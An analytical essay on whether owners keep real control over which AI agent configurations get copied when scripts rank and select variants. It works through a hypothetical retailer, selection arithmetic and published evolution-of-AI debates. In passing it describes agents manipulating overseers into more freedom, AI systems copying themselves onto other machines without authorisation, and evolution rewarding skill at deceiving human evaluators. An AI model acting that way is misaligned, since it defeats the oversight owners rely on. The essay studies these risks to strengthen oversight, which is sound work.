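# Does owner approval still decide which AI agents are copied when AI does the choosing?

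## Two views of who selects when every AI agent obeys its owner

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone. It reads a request, plans steps, calls other programs and acts on what they return. Its owner is the person or organisation it works for, who has the right to deploy it, copy it and shut it down. A set of files, called the agent's configuration, determines how it behaves. These files contain the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the prompts, the tools the agent may call, its stored memory and the surrounding code. Anyone with access to a configuration can copy it exactly or with changes. A configuration and all the modified copies that descend from it form a lineage.

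An imaginary online retailer runs two hundred copies of one AI agent configuration to answer customers' emails. Every Monday a script writes twenty variants of it, perhaps by rewording the prompt, letting the agent look up delivery records, or changing how much it writes to memory after a conversation. Each variant handles some of that week's emails. On Friday the script ranks the variants by the share of customers who do not write in again, and sends the winner to the head of customer service with a one-page summary. She approves it with a click, and by the next Monday all two hundred copies run the new version. The firm discards the other variants. One round of varying, testing and copying is a generation, so the retailer goes through fifty-two a year.

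Suppose also that every one of these agents is obedient, meaning that it does what the firm intends and never copies itself without authority. (Writers on AI safety call such an agent intent-aligned.) Much of the literature on AI risk concerns agents that are not obedient. The two views here both assume obedience, and they disagree about who or what determines which agents the retailer will be running next year.

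In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for a population to evolve by natural selection, none of which refers to living things. Individuals must differ (variation), the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in these differences (heredity). The retailer's agents meet all three conditions because the variants differ, one of them gets two hundred copies while the rest get none, and next week's variants are edited copies of this week's winner. But the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's conditions don't specify where the variants come from or why some leave more copies than others. The agents would still meet them if the head of customer service ignored the ranking and picked each winner by hand. Both sides can therefore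 agree that the agents evolve and still disagree about who selects them.

### The view that owners do the selecting

One answer is that owners do, and that agents are no more a competing population than a courier firm's vans are. Call this the owner-selection view. As an argument it runs:

1. Every agent does what its owner intends.
2. No agent copies itself, and nobody copies an agent, without the owner's authority.
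3. So whenever one configuration ends up with more copies than another, the difference traces back to a choice that an owner made.
4. So competition selects among owners and the strategies they follow. Agents multiply or disappear because of what owners decide and what happens to owners.

The vans are a fair comparison. If firms that buy a certain van do well, that van becomes common, and nobody would explain this as competition among vans. Similarly, if the retailer's agents lose customers to a rival, the retailer changes its agents or shrinks, and a lineage ends because its owner changed its mind or failed.

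On this view, agents do not evolve in a direction of their own, separate from what their owners want. The results can still be bad, because owners can be greedy or careless and competition can reward the careless ones. If the view is right, anyone who dislikes the resulting agents should look at the owners' incentives and liabilities, and at who gets to own agents.

The way companies have developed AI so far is decent evidence for this view. Boudry and Friederich point out that people decided which systems to develop, approve and put on the market, and that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They extend the point to genetic algorithms, programs that solve a problem by repeatedly mutating candidate solutions and keeping the best, because human designers still decide what to launch, abort or modify. The other side disagrees here, because launching such a program does not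 in itself specify which candidate should win.

### The reply from delegation

Critics of the owner-selection view accept that the agents obey and that the owner authorises all copying. They object that "traces back to a choice" can mean two things. The weaker meaning is that the copying would not have happened without the owner's choice. This is true of the retailer, since no variant would have spread if the firm had never set up its weekly test. The stronger meaning is that the owner's choice explains why one configuration spread rather than another. A state that authorises a lottery makes every win possible without picking the winners. Selection concerns differences in copying, so the owner-selection view needs the stronger meaning, but obedience and authority establish only the weaker one.

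The gap widens over time because selection among owners is much slower than selection among agents. The retailer's agents turn over weekly, so in a year they go through fifty-two generations under one owner and may change a great deal. Competition among owners cannot explain that change, because it happens inside a single firm. Selection among owners may eventually catch up if customers notice and leave, but only at the pace at which firms rise and fall.

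A change could spread without any agent disobeying. Suppose that some variants write longer notes on each customer than their parent did, and that longer notes help an agent settle a complaint the first time. The weekly ranking measures whether customers write again, the one-page summary reports the same figure and some sample replies, and neither covers note-keeping. Variants with longer notes will then tend to win, and by December the firm holds detailed files on several hundred thousand people. No agent went against the firm's intentions, because the firm had none about note-keeping. Note-keeping is here an unscreened trait, meaning a heritable feature that the approver doesn't check and that isn't measured by the proxy score (the measurable quantity that stands in for what the owner wants).

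A defender of owner-selection can object that a properly obedient agent would have guessed that the firm might mind, and asked. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how much "does what its owner intends" includes. If it includes raising every matter on which the owner would have a view if asked, the note-keeping example fails. But that kind of obedience is demanding, because the agent must predict opinions its owner has not yet formed, about changes that are tiny in any given week, since each winner's notes are only a little longer than its parent's.

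The defender of the owner-selection view has a better objection, that the firm can look whenever it likes. It can read the notes, change the score, or restore January's configuration from a backup, and it has these powers even if it chooses not to use them. An owner with a working veto is indeed in a different position from an owner without one, even in a year when the two behave identically. But the owner-selection view claimed that the veto affected which agents were copied, and the existence of a veto doesn't show that it did.

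### When an approval step binds

An approval step is the point at which a person can accept or refuse a candidate before anyone copies, releases or retires it. The step binds if replacing the approver with someone who always says yes would change which lineages persist.

For the retailer, this means keeping the script, the customers and the score the same, but replacing the head of customer service with automatic approval. If the firm would still be running descendants of the same configurations a year later, her approval did not constrain which agents were copied, however carefully she read the summaries.

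The number of variants an approver refuses is a poor guide to whether her approval decides which agents are copied. She may refuse a curt variant and accept a near-copy with a friendlier greeting a week later, in which case her refusal only delays the lineage. Or she may refuse nothing all year and still affect which variants are copied, because the engineers know she would never approve an agent that jokes with angry customers and so remove such variants before the ranking. If someone who approved everything replaced her, the joking variants would get through once the engineers noticed the change. The imagined replacement therefore has to last long enough for the people around the approver to adjust.

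The owner's approval can also constrain one trait and not another. It may well decide how polite the agents are but have no effect on how many notes they keep.

An approval step can be binding, in the sense that it changes which lineages survive, without getting the owner what it wants. An approver who flipped a coin would meet that standard. An owner whose approval step is not binding can still have influence. The retailer chose the score, and if it had ranked variants by cost per email, other lineages would have won. A defender of the owner-selection view can therefore fall back on the claim that the firm selects by choosing the score. The strength of that claim depends on how closely the score follows what the firm cares about and on whether anyone revises it.

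### The nearest published debate is about selfishness

The published exchange closest to this disagreement is about whether evolution will make AIs selfish. Whether owners remain the selectors is a different question, but each side relies on premises about who controls copying.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He illustrates this with a story that he calls hypothetical and far from certain. Companies at first check their AIs' work carefully. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, they drop the checks for efficiency, and firms that hold back lose to firms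 that do not. Agents under looser constraints do better because they have more options. For example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do some things that an agent told not to break the law cannot. AI generations are also short, and Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of them could pass within one human lifetime.

The first half of the story can happen even if every agent obeys its owner. Owners stop checking because checks no longer find anything, and approval becomes a formality through a series of decisions that seemed reasonable at the time. In the second half, agents manipulate their overseers into giving them more freedom, which contradicts the assumption that they obey.

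Boudry and Friederich (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI development may well meet Lewontin's minimal conditions, but they attribute the selfishness of wild animals to a narrower kind of selection, the kind that nobody directs. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully copies resemble their originals, how smoothly small changes in a design translate into small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Some populations are central cases of natural selection, while others, such as growing empires or the cells of a single body, are marginal.

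By these measures, they argue, AI is a marginal case. Developers take ideas from one another's systems, so lines of descent tangle instead of branching like a species' family tree. Systems also often change through large redesigns. They give the most weight to direction, meaning how far an intelligent agent steers what varies and what survives. The more it does so, the less Darwinian the process is, and the less reason there is to expect Darwinian results.

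Boudry and Friederich therefore model AI on domestication, which they test by asking who controls reproduction. People decide which dogs have puppies and have bred many for meekness and obedience. A dog that attacks people may not live to breed. House cats are only half domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich note that domesticated does not mean safe, because an army could breed AIs for killing and still control every copy. They also accept Hendrycks's conclusion that the danger would be grave if AIs "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without supervision.

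In April 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry wrote in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about "evolvable AI", meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios, they say, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple digital systems. They want rules that control replication, and they think some current techniques are drifting towards the ecosystem end. Boudry disputes this about their main example, a self-modifying coding agent called the Darwin Gödel Machine, because people set its benchmarks.

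That answer comes from a longer one in Boudry's essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which Quillette also published in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. The essay quotes the main objections in the PNAS paper and responds to each.

One objection to the domestication model is that it presumes central control over copying and variation. When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can easily copy and modify it, and users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which versions thrive. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came out of countless decisions, often unconscious ones, by thousands of people, and a variety of tastes makes it less likely that all AIs converge on one selfish type. This seems a reasonable answer to the worry about selfishness,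 but it concedes much of the objection about who selects, because a breeder who selects unconsciously is not choosing where the breed is going.

The PNAS paper adds that selection acts at several stages. A laboratory may select for docility, and a platform that deploys the model may then select for engagement or for evading filters, which brings back traits the laboratory had removed. Boudry accepts that this is harmful and compares it to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He argues that the harm came from people who wanted profit, not from blind evolution. His argument is close to the owner-selection view, applied to a chain of owners.

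The most serious objection is about controllability. People selected farm animals for things like milk and fur, which have little to do with how easy the animals are to control. Müller and colleagues expect people to select AIs for cognitive ability, but people can control animals because people have the greater cognitive ability. Selecting for that trait may therefore weaken people's control over AIs. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example is not very strong, because a chess program acts only on a board, and nobody has ever asked one to manage a budget or judge its own successors. His general claim, that greater ability does not bring a wish to dominate, could still be true, but the retailer's question doesn't depend on it. A head of customer service who can no longer follow why the winning variant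 wins has lost some control even if no agent wants anything.

In July 2026 PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's case as a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. It agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but said the paper overstated how near it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the precautionary principle and made three claims. First, even careful breeding can go wrong, because tests of complex systems are "phenotypic", meaning they examine behaviour and so can miss rare catastrophic failures. Second, deception gives an AI leverage over people, wherever the deception comes from. Third, researchers have already shown AI systems replicating themselves without explicit prompting and copying themselves onto other machines without authorisation. The reply says this is not yet a result of evolution but opens a way to it.

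Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepted that tests will probably be phenotypic and that this carries some risk, but added that all breeding worked this way until recently, since people bred dogs for thousands of years with no idea of genetics. He conceded nothing on deception. A moth's false eyespots help its genes spread by fooling predators, but he argued that nothing about a language model's propagation depends on how well it deceives anyone. That claim looks doubtful for the retailer. If an agent's misleading assurances stop customers from writing again, its configuration is copied two hundred times. This is the feedback loop that Boudry finds missing, run by a script with a person clicking a button at the end, and it doesn't require the script or the agent to intend any deception.

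Boudry and Friederich's own example of potatoes shows that controlling reproduction can guarantee little about the resulting traits. Breeders have often produced potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The plants were fully domesticated because people controlled which of them reproduced, but nobody chose to make them poisonous.

Whether owners choose which agents are copied is therefore a separate question from whether those agents are docile or dangerous, and answering one does not answer the other. An owner that deliberately breeds ruthless trading agents and checks each one gets something like selfish AIs while still fully controlling which are copied. The retailer may end the year with agents whose character no one at the firm picked, yet every one of them will still be helpful and ready to be switched off.

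Rana and Singh (2026) later raised a difficulty that applies to both questions. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also in PNAS, they wrote that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings is useful, but that regulators will struggle to use it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. The removal test is narrower than what they ask for because it applies to one approval step at a time, but a firm could in principle run it.

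### What selection acts on

The argument so far assumes that an owner copies or discards a configuration as a whole. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives reasons to doubt this in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He argues that selection in machine learning acts on components. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, and researchers pick architectures that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably yield useful systems, and data that lead to the behaviour they want. None of this selection targets a system's own persistence. Organisms are different, he says, because an animal that fails to keep itself alive does not pass on its pattern, so self-preservation underlies everything else that evolution built. Much AI now also runs as a loose assembly of models called up for one task, with no lasting entity that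 could survive or perish.

Drexler uses this to argue against the expectation that AIs will develop survival drives. It also complicates the retailer's position. The firm probably rents its model from a large developer and writes its own prompts. If the developer replaces the model, the retailer's prompts survive but the weights do not, and it is unclear whether the lineage has survived. It seems sensible to ask separately, for each component, whether the owner's approval decides what is copied. The head of customer service may decide which prompts are kept, but she has no influence over the weights beyond her firm's freedom to change supplier. People at the developer who have never heard of the retailer give the approval that counts for the weights.

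In other respects Drexler agrees with the owner-selection view. He too compares AI development to animal breeding, with usefulness to people as the criterion, and Boudry cites him as having reached similar views independently. But Drexler also draws a warning from the comparison that proponents of owner selection tend to overlook. Systems that people select for pleasing them may become very good at giving people what they appear to want. He points to social media algorithms, which do what their makers selected them to do and still produce addiction and polarisation. The makers chose the metric, but it would be odd to say they chose the polarisation that resulted.

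In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin called breeding of this sort unconscious selection, to distinguish it from methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a result he has in mind. A man who keeps pointers, he wrote, tries to get good dogs and breeds from his best, with no wish or expectation of altering the breed permanently. Over generations he alters it anyway. Darwin's best illustration, taken from the veterinary writer William Youatt, is two flocks of Leicester sheep. Their owners, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, had both bred purely from Robert Bakewell's stock for more than fifty years, and nobody suspected either of bringing in other blood. By the end the two flocks looked like different varieties. Presumably both men chose which rams went to which ewes each year, and neither had set out to make a new kind of sheep.

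Their approval would very likely count as binding under the removal test, because if either owner had let every ram breed, his flock would have turned out differently. The owner-selection view is therefore right that the owners' choices made the difference to the Leicester sheep. But the case doesn't show that the result reflected what the owners were after. Approval can be binding even when the approver has no goal in mind. The retailer may be in that position with traits that its head of customer service does respond to, such as a confident tone in the sample replies. She likes that tone a little more each Friday, without ever having decided that the firm's agents should sound sure of themselves.

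In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make a related argument about whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well in part because they depended on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, that dependence weakens, and institutions can drift away from human interests without any AI seizing power. Competition pushes each firm and government to hand over a little more, and losing influence in one sphere makes further losses harder to resist in the others. Critics on AI-safety forums have objected that people will still own the capital, that their AIs, if obedient, will tell them what is going on when asked, and that owners who see things going badly for them will step in. The objection is strong for an owner who asks good questions about a few important systems,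 but it does little for people who own no capital and lived by their wages. It also relies on owners being aware of what is happening, whereas which agents persist depends on whether an aware owner then refuses something that rivals are accepting, when refusal costs money.

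## When an approval step changes which agents are copied: a worked model

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that Hendrycks's paper had no model. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and asked why the paper reached such an extreme conclusion without one. He wanted any model to include two things. First, people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they came to prefer GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AIs should evolve to please people, at least for a while. Second, people can offer AIs contracts like those employers offer staff, with rewards that depend on results.

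Contracts matter less when every agent is obedient. But the remark about pleasing people is a short version of the owner-selection view, and a model can show how far that view holds.

Six months later, in a post called *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the blog linked to a model whose results were much bleaker than Cowen's hunch. The paper of the same name (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy of firms that buy machines. The software in each machine decides how much of its output goes to consumers and how much goes into building more machines with the same software. People control the electricity, so they can cut off power to a machine they dislike. In the efficient version of this economy, each machine builds exactly one replacement and uses the rest of its output for consumer goods. Ely and Szentes then suppose that a copying error makes a few machines build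 slightly more than one.

If buyers know exactly which software a machine runs, the market can price the faulty machines at nothing. Firms then have no reason to give those machines much electricity, so the faulty machines multiply no faster than the others. If buyers can't tell machines apart, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the rest and outbreed them, and the only stable outcome is an economy that builds machines and nothing else. If buyers see a noisy signal of what each machine has built, the efficient economy is unstable, however precise the signal. A small deviation gives a machine a small advantage in copying, but as the deviation gets smaller, the market's ability to penalise it shrinks much faster than the advantage does.

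This is a good reason to worry about small differences that nobody can quite see, but it depends on the strong assumption that nobody can edit the software. A stability result also doesn't show how fast a variant would spread. A variant that leaves 1% more copies than its rivals needs about 700 generations to grow from one agent in a thousand to half the population. That is thirteen years for a retailer with weekly generations, and a month if a generation takes an hour.

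More recent work gives people a larger role. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), for instance, the reproduction of AI lineages depends on how people respond to them. The retailer's case needs a simpler model, in which an owner delegates the search, can refuse what it finds, and can change the rules.

### Changes among owners and changes among agents

The usual tool for this is an equation that George Price, a chemist who had turned to genetics, worked out in London in the late 1960s. It describes how the average of any trait changes in a population where some members leave more copies than others. Hendrycks cites it because it contains no reference to genes, so it applies to software as readily as to sheep. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the ordinary version, which treats the whole population as one group. A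 version with two levels separates what happens between owners from what happens among the agents of each owner:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(Wᵢ, Zᵢ) + E[Covᵢ(wᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ)] + E[wᵢⱼ Δzᵢⱼ]

Here zᵢⱼ is the amount of the trait in agent j of owner i, and wᵢⱼ is the number of copies that agent leaves in the next generation. Zᵢ and Wᵢ are the averages of these over all of owner i's agents, and w̄ is the average number of copies across all owners' agents. Δzᵢⱼ is the average amount of the trait in an agent's copies minus the amount in the agent itself. E is an average that counts every agent equally, and Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together.

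The change in the average trait has three sources. Owners whose agents have more of the trait may expand (the between-owner term). Agents with more of the trait may get more copies than others with the same owner (the within-owner term). Copies may also differ systematically from their originals (the transmission term).

Suppose two retailers have a hundred agents each, and the trait is the number of lines of notes an agent keeps on each customer. At the first firm, half the agents write one line and half write three. At the second, half write three and half write five, so the average across both firms is three. Customers dislike long notes, so in the next generation the second firm shrinks to eighty agents and the first grows to a hundred and twenty. But within each firm, the script makes three times as many copies of the agents with longer notes as of the others. The new average is 3.3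 lines. Competition between the firms lowered it by 0.2, and selection within them raised it by 0.5. The transmission term is zero because every copy writes as much as its original.

Both sides in the dispute about owner approval can accept this arithmetic. Supporters of the owner-selection view claim that owners determine the within-owner term because they decide how many copies each agent gets. The reply from delegation is that a script determines it, often on a basis the owner has not considered. The covariance can't settle this, because the term is 0.5 whether both owners read every note and liked the long ones or neither ever opened one.

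In Harris's model, people control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get, but the programs determine which descendants come up for selection. If agents write their own successors, owners could therefore control the within-owner term completely but not the transmission term. The retailer's script makes blind edits, which are as likely to shorten an agent's notes as to lengthen them, so the transmission term can stay at zero in what follows.

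### The best of a hundred

In this model, the retailer tests a hundred variants a week instead of twenty. Their proxy scores follow a bell curve centered on the parent's score, and the unit is the standard deviation of one week's scores (about two-thirds of variants fall within one standard deviation of the average). All numbers from here on are illustrative.

The best of a hundred such variants is expected to score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The expected advantage is 1.9 with twenty variants and rises only to 3.2 with a thousand. Because variants take resources to make and test, there is a best number to try, which *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) sets out to calculate.

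The winner then goes to the head of customer service. Suppose she judges agents by how well they treat people, and that this is, for now, unrelated to the proxy score. She refuses any winner in the worst 7% by her criterion, and the runner-up then goes to her instead. The agents she accepts are better on her criterion by about 0.14 standard deviations than if she approved every winner, which is the average of a bell curve with its bottom 7% cut off. Refusing half of all candidates would add 0.8. To add 2.5, as the search does on the proxy score, she would have to refuse more than 98%.

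The search's 2.5 is measured on the proxy score and the approver's figure on the owner's criterion, so the search is not necessarily eighteen times as powerful as the approver. In this model, the search improves the owner's criterion by 2.5 times the correlation between that criterion and the proxy score. A correlation of 1 means that the two always rise and fall together, and 0 means that neither helps predict the other. At a correlation of 0.06, the search and the approver improve the owner's criterion about equally, and below that the approver improves it more.

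If the correlation is perfect, the score measures exactly what the owner wants. The best of a hundred agents by score is then also the best by her criterion, and she never sees a winner from the bottom 7%. Her approval doesn't change which agents are copied, because a rubber stamp would let through the same ones. But she loses nothing by delegating, because however many generations pass, the firm runs the agents she would have picked by hand if she had had the time. In this case, the claim that an owner selects by choosing the score is clearly right.

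The approval step is at least harmless to the owner. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, a mathematical study of safety in populations of AI agents that reproduce, Cadotte (2026) insists on measuring human interests separately from reproductive success, because a lineage can spread while people become worse off. The same caution applies to an owner's approval criterion, which may leave out customers' interests.

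### Traits that nobody scores

Suppose the proxy score fits the owner's criterion well, but neither covers note length. Longer notes help an agent slightly, so note length correlates with the score at 0.1 and accounts for only 1% of the variation in scores. The winner scores 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so its note length is on average 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25 standard deviations above the mean.

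Suppose the first agent's notes average sixty words per customer, and variants in any one week differ from their parent by about five words. The weekly winner then writes on average one and a quarter words more than its parent, which nobody would notice. After fifty-two weeks the average note is 125 words long, and the firm's files on its customers have doubled in size.

A neutral trait, one that has no correlation with the score, drifts at random. The winner may have more or less of it than its parent, and each week's change is independent of the last. The trait's typical distance from its starting point grows only with the square root of the number of generations. After a year it is typically about seven standard deviations above or below where it started. Note length also drifts at random, on top of its steady climb, and for about the first sixteen weeks the drift is larger than the climb.

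The two kinds of change look different over longer periods and across many firms. If a thousand retailers began with the same agent and used the same score, each would end up with a different value of a neutral trait and the average would hardly move, while their notes would mostly get longer together. If an unscreened trait moves the same way at firms that never consulted each other, the score they share is a likelier explanation than chance.

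The head of customer service could stop the notes from getting longer by reading them each week and refusing the winners with the longest notes, about one in seven. Her 7% refusal rate would be enough to remove more than half of the increase if she based those refusals on note length. A trait that correlates with the score at 0.5 is much harder to hold back, and she would have to refuse about four winners in five. A modest veto is therefore enough to control weakly correlated traits, but she bases her refusals on something else.

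Judging candidates one at a time can also miss a change in the mix of agents. Cadotte proves that selection can raise a population's average rate of unauthorised copying above a certified limit while every agent's own rate stays fixed. The same can happen with ordinary mistakes at an obedient firm. Suppose the retailer has approved two configurations. The first sends a customer somebody else's details in one conversation in a thousand, the second in one in a hundred, and the firm's limit for its agents as a whole is one in two hundred. At first only a tenth of the agents use the second configuration, and the average is around one in five hundred. If the script gives each agent of the second configuration one and a half times as many copies each week as each agent of the first, the firm passes its limit within five weeks, although no new candidate has come up for approval and neither configuration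 has changed.

The steady climb in note length depends on copies inheriting the whole of their parent's trait, the correlation staying at 0.1, and each week's variants scattering as widely as the last week's. Real correlations may well fade as notes get longer. A somewhat fuller note helps an agent settle a complaint, but a ten-page one probably doesn't, and at that point the score would limit note length without anyone intervening.

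The assumption of fresh variation is the most doubtful. Harris's derivation shows that without mutation, average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by its average, so progress stops once the variants no longer differ. Mutation supplies new differences, but there must be some limit to how well a prompt can answer an email about a late parcel. Harris also shows that fitness settles at its ceiling if that ceiling is finite and every program has some minimum chance of leaving a locked copy, which only ever reproduces itself. A retailer that always keeps last week's agent among the candidates does something similar. Once the agent's score stops rising, the pressure on note length should fade too, and note length would drift instead of increasing.

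### Weeks, releases and tenures

Hendrycks argues that what counts in evolution is the number of generations and not the time they take. For an owner the useful number is how many generations pass between the occasions on which somebody takes a proper look. Such occasions often come with a new model or a new boss. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, so a firm that rented the latest version had reason to re-examine its agents about every three months. Equilar, a company that collects data on executives, put the median tenure of chief executives in the S&P 500 at 4.8 years in 2022. At one generation a week, and in standard deviations of one week's variation, the model gives:

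| Period | Generations | Expected change in a trait with a 0.1 correlation | Typical wandering of a neutral trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Between model releases (three months) | 13 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| One year | 52 | 13 | 7 |
| A chief executive's tenure (4.8 years) | 250 | 63 | 16 |

With hourly generations, one tenure would cover about 42,000 of them. The model would not hold for that long, because the variation or the correlation would disappear long before the tenure ended. Even with weekly generations, a chief executive who loses the job over badly behaved agents will typically have overseen about 250 rounds of selection by then.

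An owner can do much better with a periodic veto, on two conditions. The first is that the reviewer can see the drift, which depends on what she compares. Suppose the head of customer service can spot a change in note length only if it exceeds three standard deviations. If she compares each winner with last week's agent, she will see such a jump about once in six years. If she compares December's agent with a copy she saved in January, she will see the difference about nine times out of ten. An approval step that always shows the new agent beside its immediate predecessor therefore nearly hides gradual change.

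The drift must also be reversible. Restoring an old configuration is easy. If a firm compares its agents with a fixed reference every quarter and goes back when the notes have grown, it keeps the expected drift to about three standard deviations instead of sixty. But going back also loses a quarter's improvement in the score, and it can't undo everything. The files on several hundred thousand customers still exist after the agent that wrote them is gone, and someone may already have stolen them.

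Suppose the reviewer compromises and removes half of the accumulated drift each quarter. The notes at the retailer would then settle at about 6.5 standard deviations above the starting point just before each review, because the search keeps adding drift between reviews. Cadotte's work on escaped agents covers a case with the same arithmetic. In it, monitoring removes unauthorised copies fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every escaped line dies out, but the authorised agents keep producing new escapes. If they do so at a constant rate, the number of unauthorised agents settles at a positive level. If the authorised population grows, the unauthorised one grows with it.

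The firm can remedy this by measuring note length and subtracting a tenth of it from the search score (with both in standard deviations). The winner's notes are then on average no longer than its parent's, and the weekly gain in the original score falls by about half of one per cent. To achieve as much with a weekly veto, a careful reader would have to refuse a candidate every couple of months indefinitely. So an owner who can rewrite the score has much more power over the agents than one who can only turn candidates down, provided the owner knows which trait to put in the score, which the retailer did not.

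### What a low refusal rate leaves open

A low refusal rate doesn't prove that approval by the head of customer service has no effect, because the retailer's engineers can remove in advance the variants she would refuse. In the model, if the engineers delete the worst 7% of variants by her criterion before the script ranks the rest, she refuses nothing. The agents that reach her are still better on that criterion by 0.14 standard deviations, the same as when she refused variants herself.

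She would also rarely refuse a variant if the score were a good guide to her own criterion. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two, a winner is typically well above average by that criterion, and only about one in a thousand would rank as low as the worst 7% of ordinary variants. Or she might refuse nothing because she is tired and has forty other things to approve. A refusal rate near zero could therefore mean that the score is well chosen, that her staff anticipate what she would refuse, or that she has stopped reading what she approves.

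Anticipation can also go wrong, when candidates get better at passing the approval step without becoming more capable. Harris models a case in which an AI's fitness is the sum of its capability and its skill at deceiving its human evaluators. Under his conditions for convergence, evolution maximises both. He concludes that it may be safer to base reproduction on objective tests than on human judgment. He adds that automated scoring could still reward an AI for gaming the test, but would not specifically reward deceiving people.

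That conclusion is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix delegation by giving the approver more say. The head of customer service judges partly by sample replies, so the ability to write samples she likes helps a variant spread. The more weight her opinion carries, and the more often the script learns from her verdicts, the faster this ability spreads. Her judgment is safest when she uses it to check a few things she can examine directly, and cases she picks herself instead of the ones in the summary.

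A firm can learn more by looking at the variants that never reached the approver. If the engineers threw some out because "she'd never accept that", her approval still affects which agents are copied. The firm can also occasionally submit a candidate that she ought to refuse, to see whether she still reads the submissions. Both checks take little effort, but neither replaces the removal test, because an approver who reads carefully may be looking for the wrong trait.

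### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, offers a theory of why someone with the right to decide so often ends up agreeing. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Whether someone with formal authority also has real authority depends on the information they have.

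In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects, and neither knows at the start what each is worth. Each can make an effort to find out. At least one project is so bad that doing nothing is better than picking at random. If the boss learns what the projects are worth, she chooses the one she likes best. If only the subordinate learns, he recommends his favourite and she approves it. She knows it may not be the best one for her, but their interests overlap enough that it is better for her than doing nothing, and she has no basis for choosing another.

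If the boss becomes informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − E) × e of cases. For example, if the boss learns enough to judge one decision in ten and the subordinate finds a good project 95% of the time, the subordinate's choice stands in about 86% of cases, even though the boss keeps the right to overrule it. If the boss supervises more subordinates, she gives each one less attention, so their real authority rises.

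The boss in this model approves because saying yes is the right decision given what she knows, not because she is lazy. This applies fairly strongly to the retailer. A winner that is 2.5 standard deviations up on a decent score is probably better than last week's agent, so the head of customer service acts sensibly when she approves it each Friday. Even so, after fifty-two such approvals, the script has still chosen the agents. The owner-selection view is correct that the owner keeps formal authority throughout. The delegation argument is that real authority passes to whatever has the information.

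Part of Aghion and Tirole's theory doesn't apply to obedient agents. Their subordinate has preferences of his own and works less hard if he expects the boss to overrule him, which gives her a reason to hold back and sometimes to hand over formal authority altogether. An obedient agent has no such preferences, so its owner can interfere as much as she likes without discouraging it, though she might discourage the engineers. In that respect she is better off than a boss with human subordinates, which gives some support to Cowen's optimism about contracts. She still has to make the effort to become informed, but obedient agents can reduce that effort by explaining what has changed, if someone asks them.

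### What each view needs

Neither view is true of all owners. Five conditions determine which view better describes a given firm, and a firm can meet them for one trait but not for another.

- How well the proxy score fits what the owner wants. With a perfect fit, an owner can delegate everything and still get the agents she would have chosen. The reply from delegation doesn't need a bad score. It needs a trait that matters to somebody, has a small but lasting correlation with the score, and goes unchecked.
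- Whether anyone can see the drift. Owner selection requires a measure of the trait itself and a fixed reference to compare it with. Ely and Szentes's result suggests that being able to see large deviations is not enough if small ones accumulate, at least where nobody can edit the software.
- How many generations pass between reviews. A weekly approver who looks at the right trait can hold a weak drift at zero, and a quarterly one can keep it small. With hourly generations even a quarterly review comes after more than two thousand rounds of selection, and the reply becomes hard to resist unless the score itself includes the trait.
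- What it costs to refuse. Taking the runner-up out of a hundred variants costs about a third of a standard deviation on the score for that week, which a firm would hardly feel. Restoring last January's agent costs a year of improvement, and rivals who have kept theirs make that dearer still. The owner-selection view needs owners who will pay for the second kind of refusal as well as the first.
- Who can edit the selection rule. An owner who can change the score, and who knows what to put in it, can stop a drift at its source for almost nothing. If the score belongs to a supplier, or if the search can revise its own way of scoring variants and choosing parents, the owner is left with the veto, which in this example is worth 0.14 standard deviations a week on the one criterion she applies.

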